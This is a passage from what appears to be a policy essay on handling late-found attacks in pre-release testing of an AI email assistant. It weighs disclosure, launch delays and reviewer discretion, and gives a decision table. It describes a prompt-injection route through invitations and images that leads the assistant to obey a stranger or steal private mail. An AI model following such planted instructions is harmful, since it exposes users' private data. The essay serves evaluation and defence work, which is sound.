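If the tester finds the original attack the day before release, the pass and the ranking don't change, but the company may have to decide whether to launch before the 100 held-out cases are finished, with only a few reproduced successes as evidence. It could postpone the launch by several days, or launch on time with image reading switched off in invitations. A delay is more expensive this close to release, but the theft of private mail would be just as serious.

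If the attack only makes the assistant send a harmless email, such as a greeting to the user, the evaluator should still tell the company, because the assistant obeyed a stranger's instructions. CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent is a good reason to spend a few days looking for worse effects. If the testers find none, the company can release on time. The assistant would also pass the plan written around the attacker, because a greeting isn't one of the forbidden outcomes. The next version should include the same route, but with goals that could hurt someone.

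| Decision | Original attack | Needs stolen credentials | Found the day before release | Sends only a harmless email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a minor finding |
| Delay release | Yes | Probably not | Yes, or launch without image reading | No, if a further search finds nothing worse |
| Change the pass result under the agreed plan | No | No | No | No |
| Enter the current ranking | No | No | No | No |
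| Join the next version | Yes | Only with a stronger attacker in the threat model | Yes | Yes, with harmful goals |
| Retest the rival | Before any ranking that includes the attack | Only if the class joins the next version | Before any ranking that includes the attack | With the next version |

### The problem of discretion

The strongest objection to the proposal is that almost every decision here required someone's judgement. An evaluator who wants publicity can call any late discovery serious, and a developer who wants to launch can call any attacker unrealistic or say the test environment wasn't safe enough to repeat the attack. A fixed list gives both less to argue about once testing begins.

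A list of attack classes still leaves room for discretion, because the parties can influence it when they negotiate the classes and when they argue over what those classes cover, such as whether an invitation counts as an email. They can limit the reviewer's discretion by choosing the reviewer before the test, setting a deadline for decisions and publishing the reasons for both admissions and refusals. Readers could then notice if the reviewer admitted every late attack on one company's products and refused every one on another's. But this would take many published decisions, and it would do little for the first company the reviewer treated unfairly.

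Keeping most late classes out of the current score limits how much a biased reviewer can distort a pass or a ranking. It gives much less protection against an unjustified delay to release, which could hurt the company more than a failed test. The decision to delay depends on a rough estimate of how much harm a weakness might cause. A company worried about unjustified delays should negotiate the grounds for them as carefully as the pass mark.
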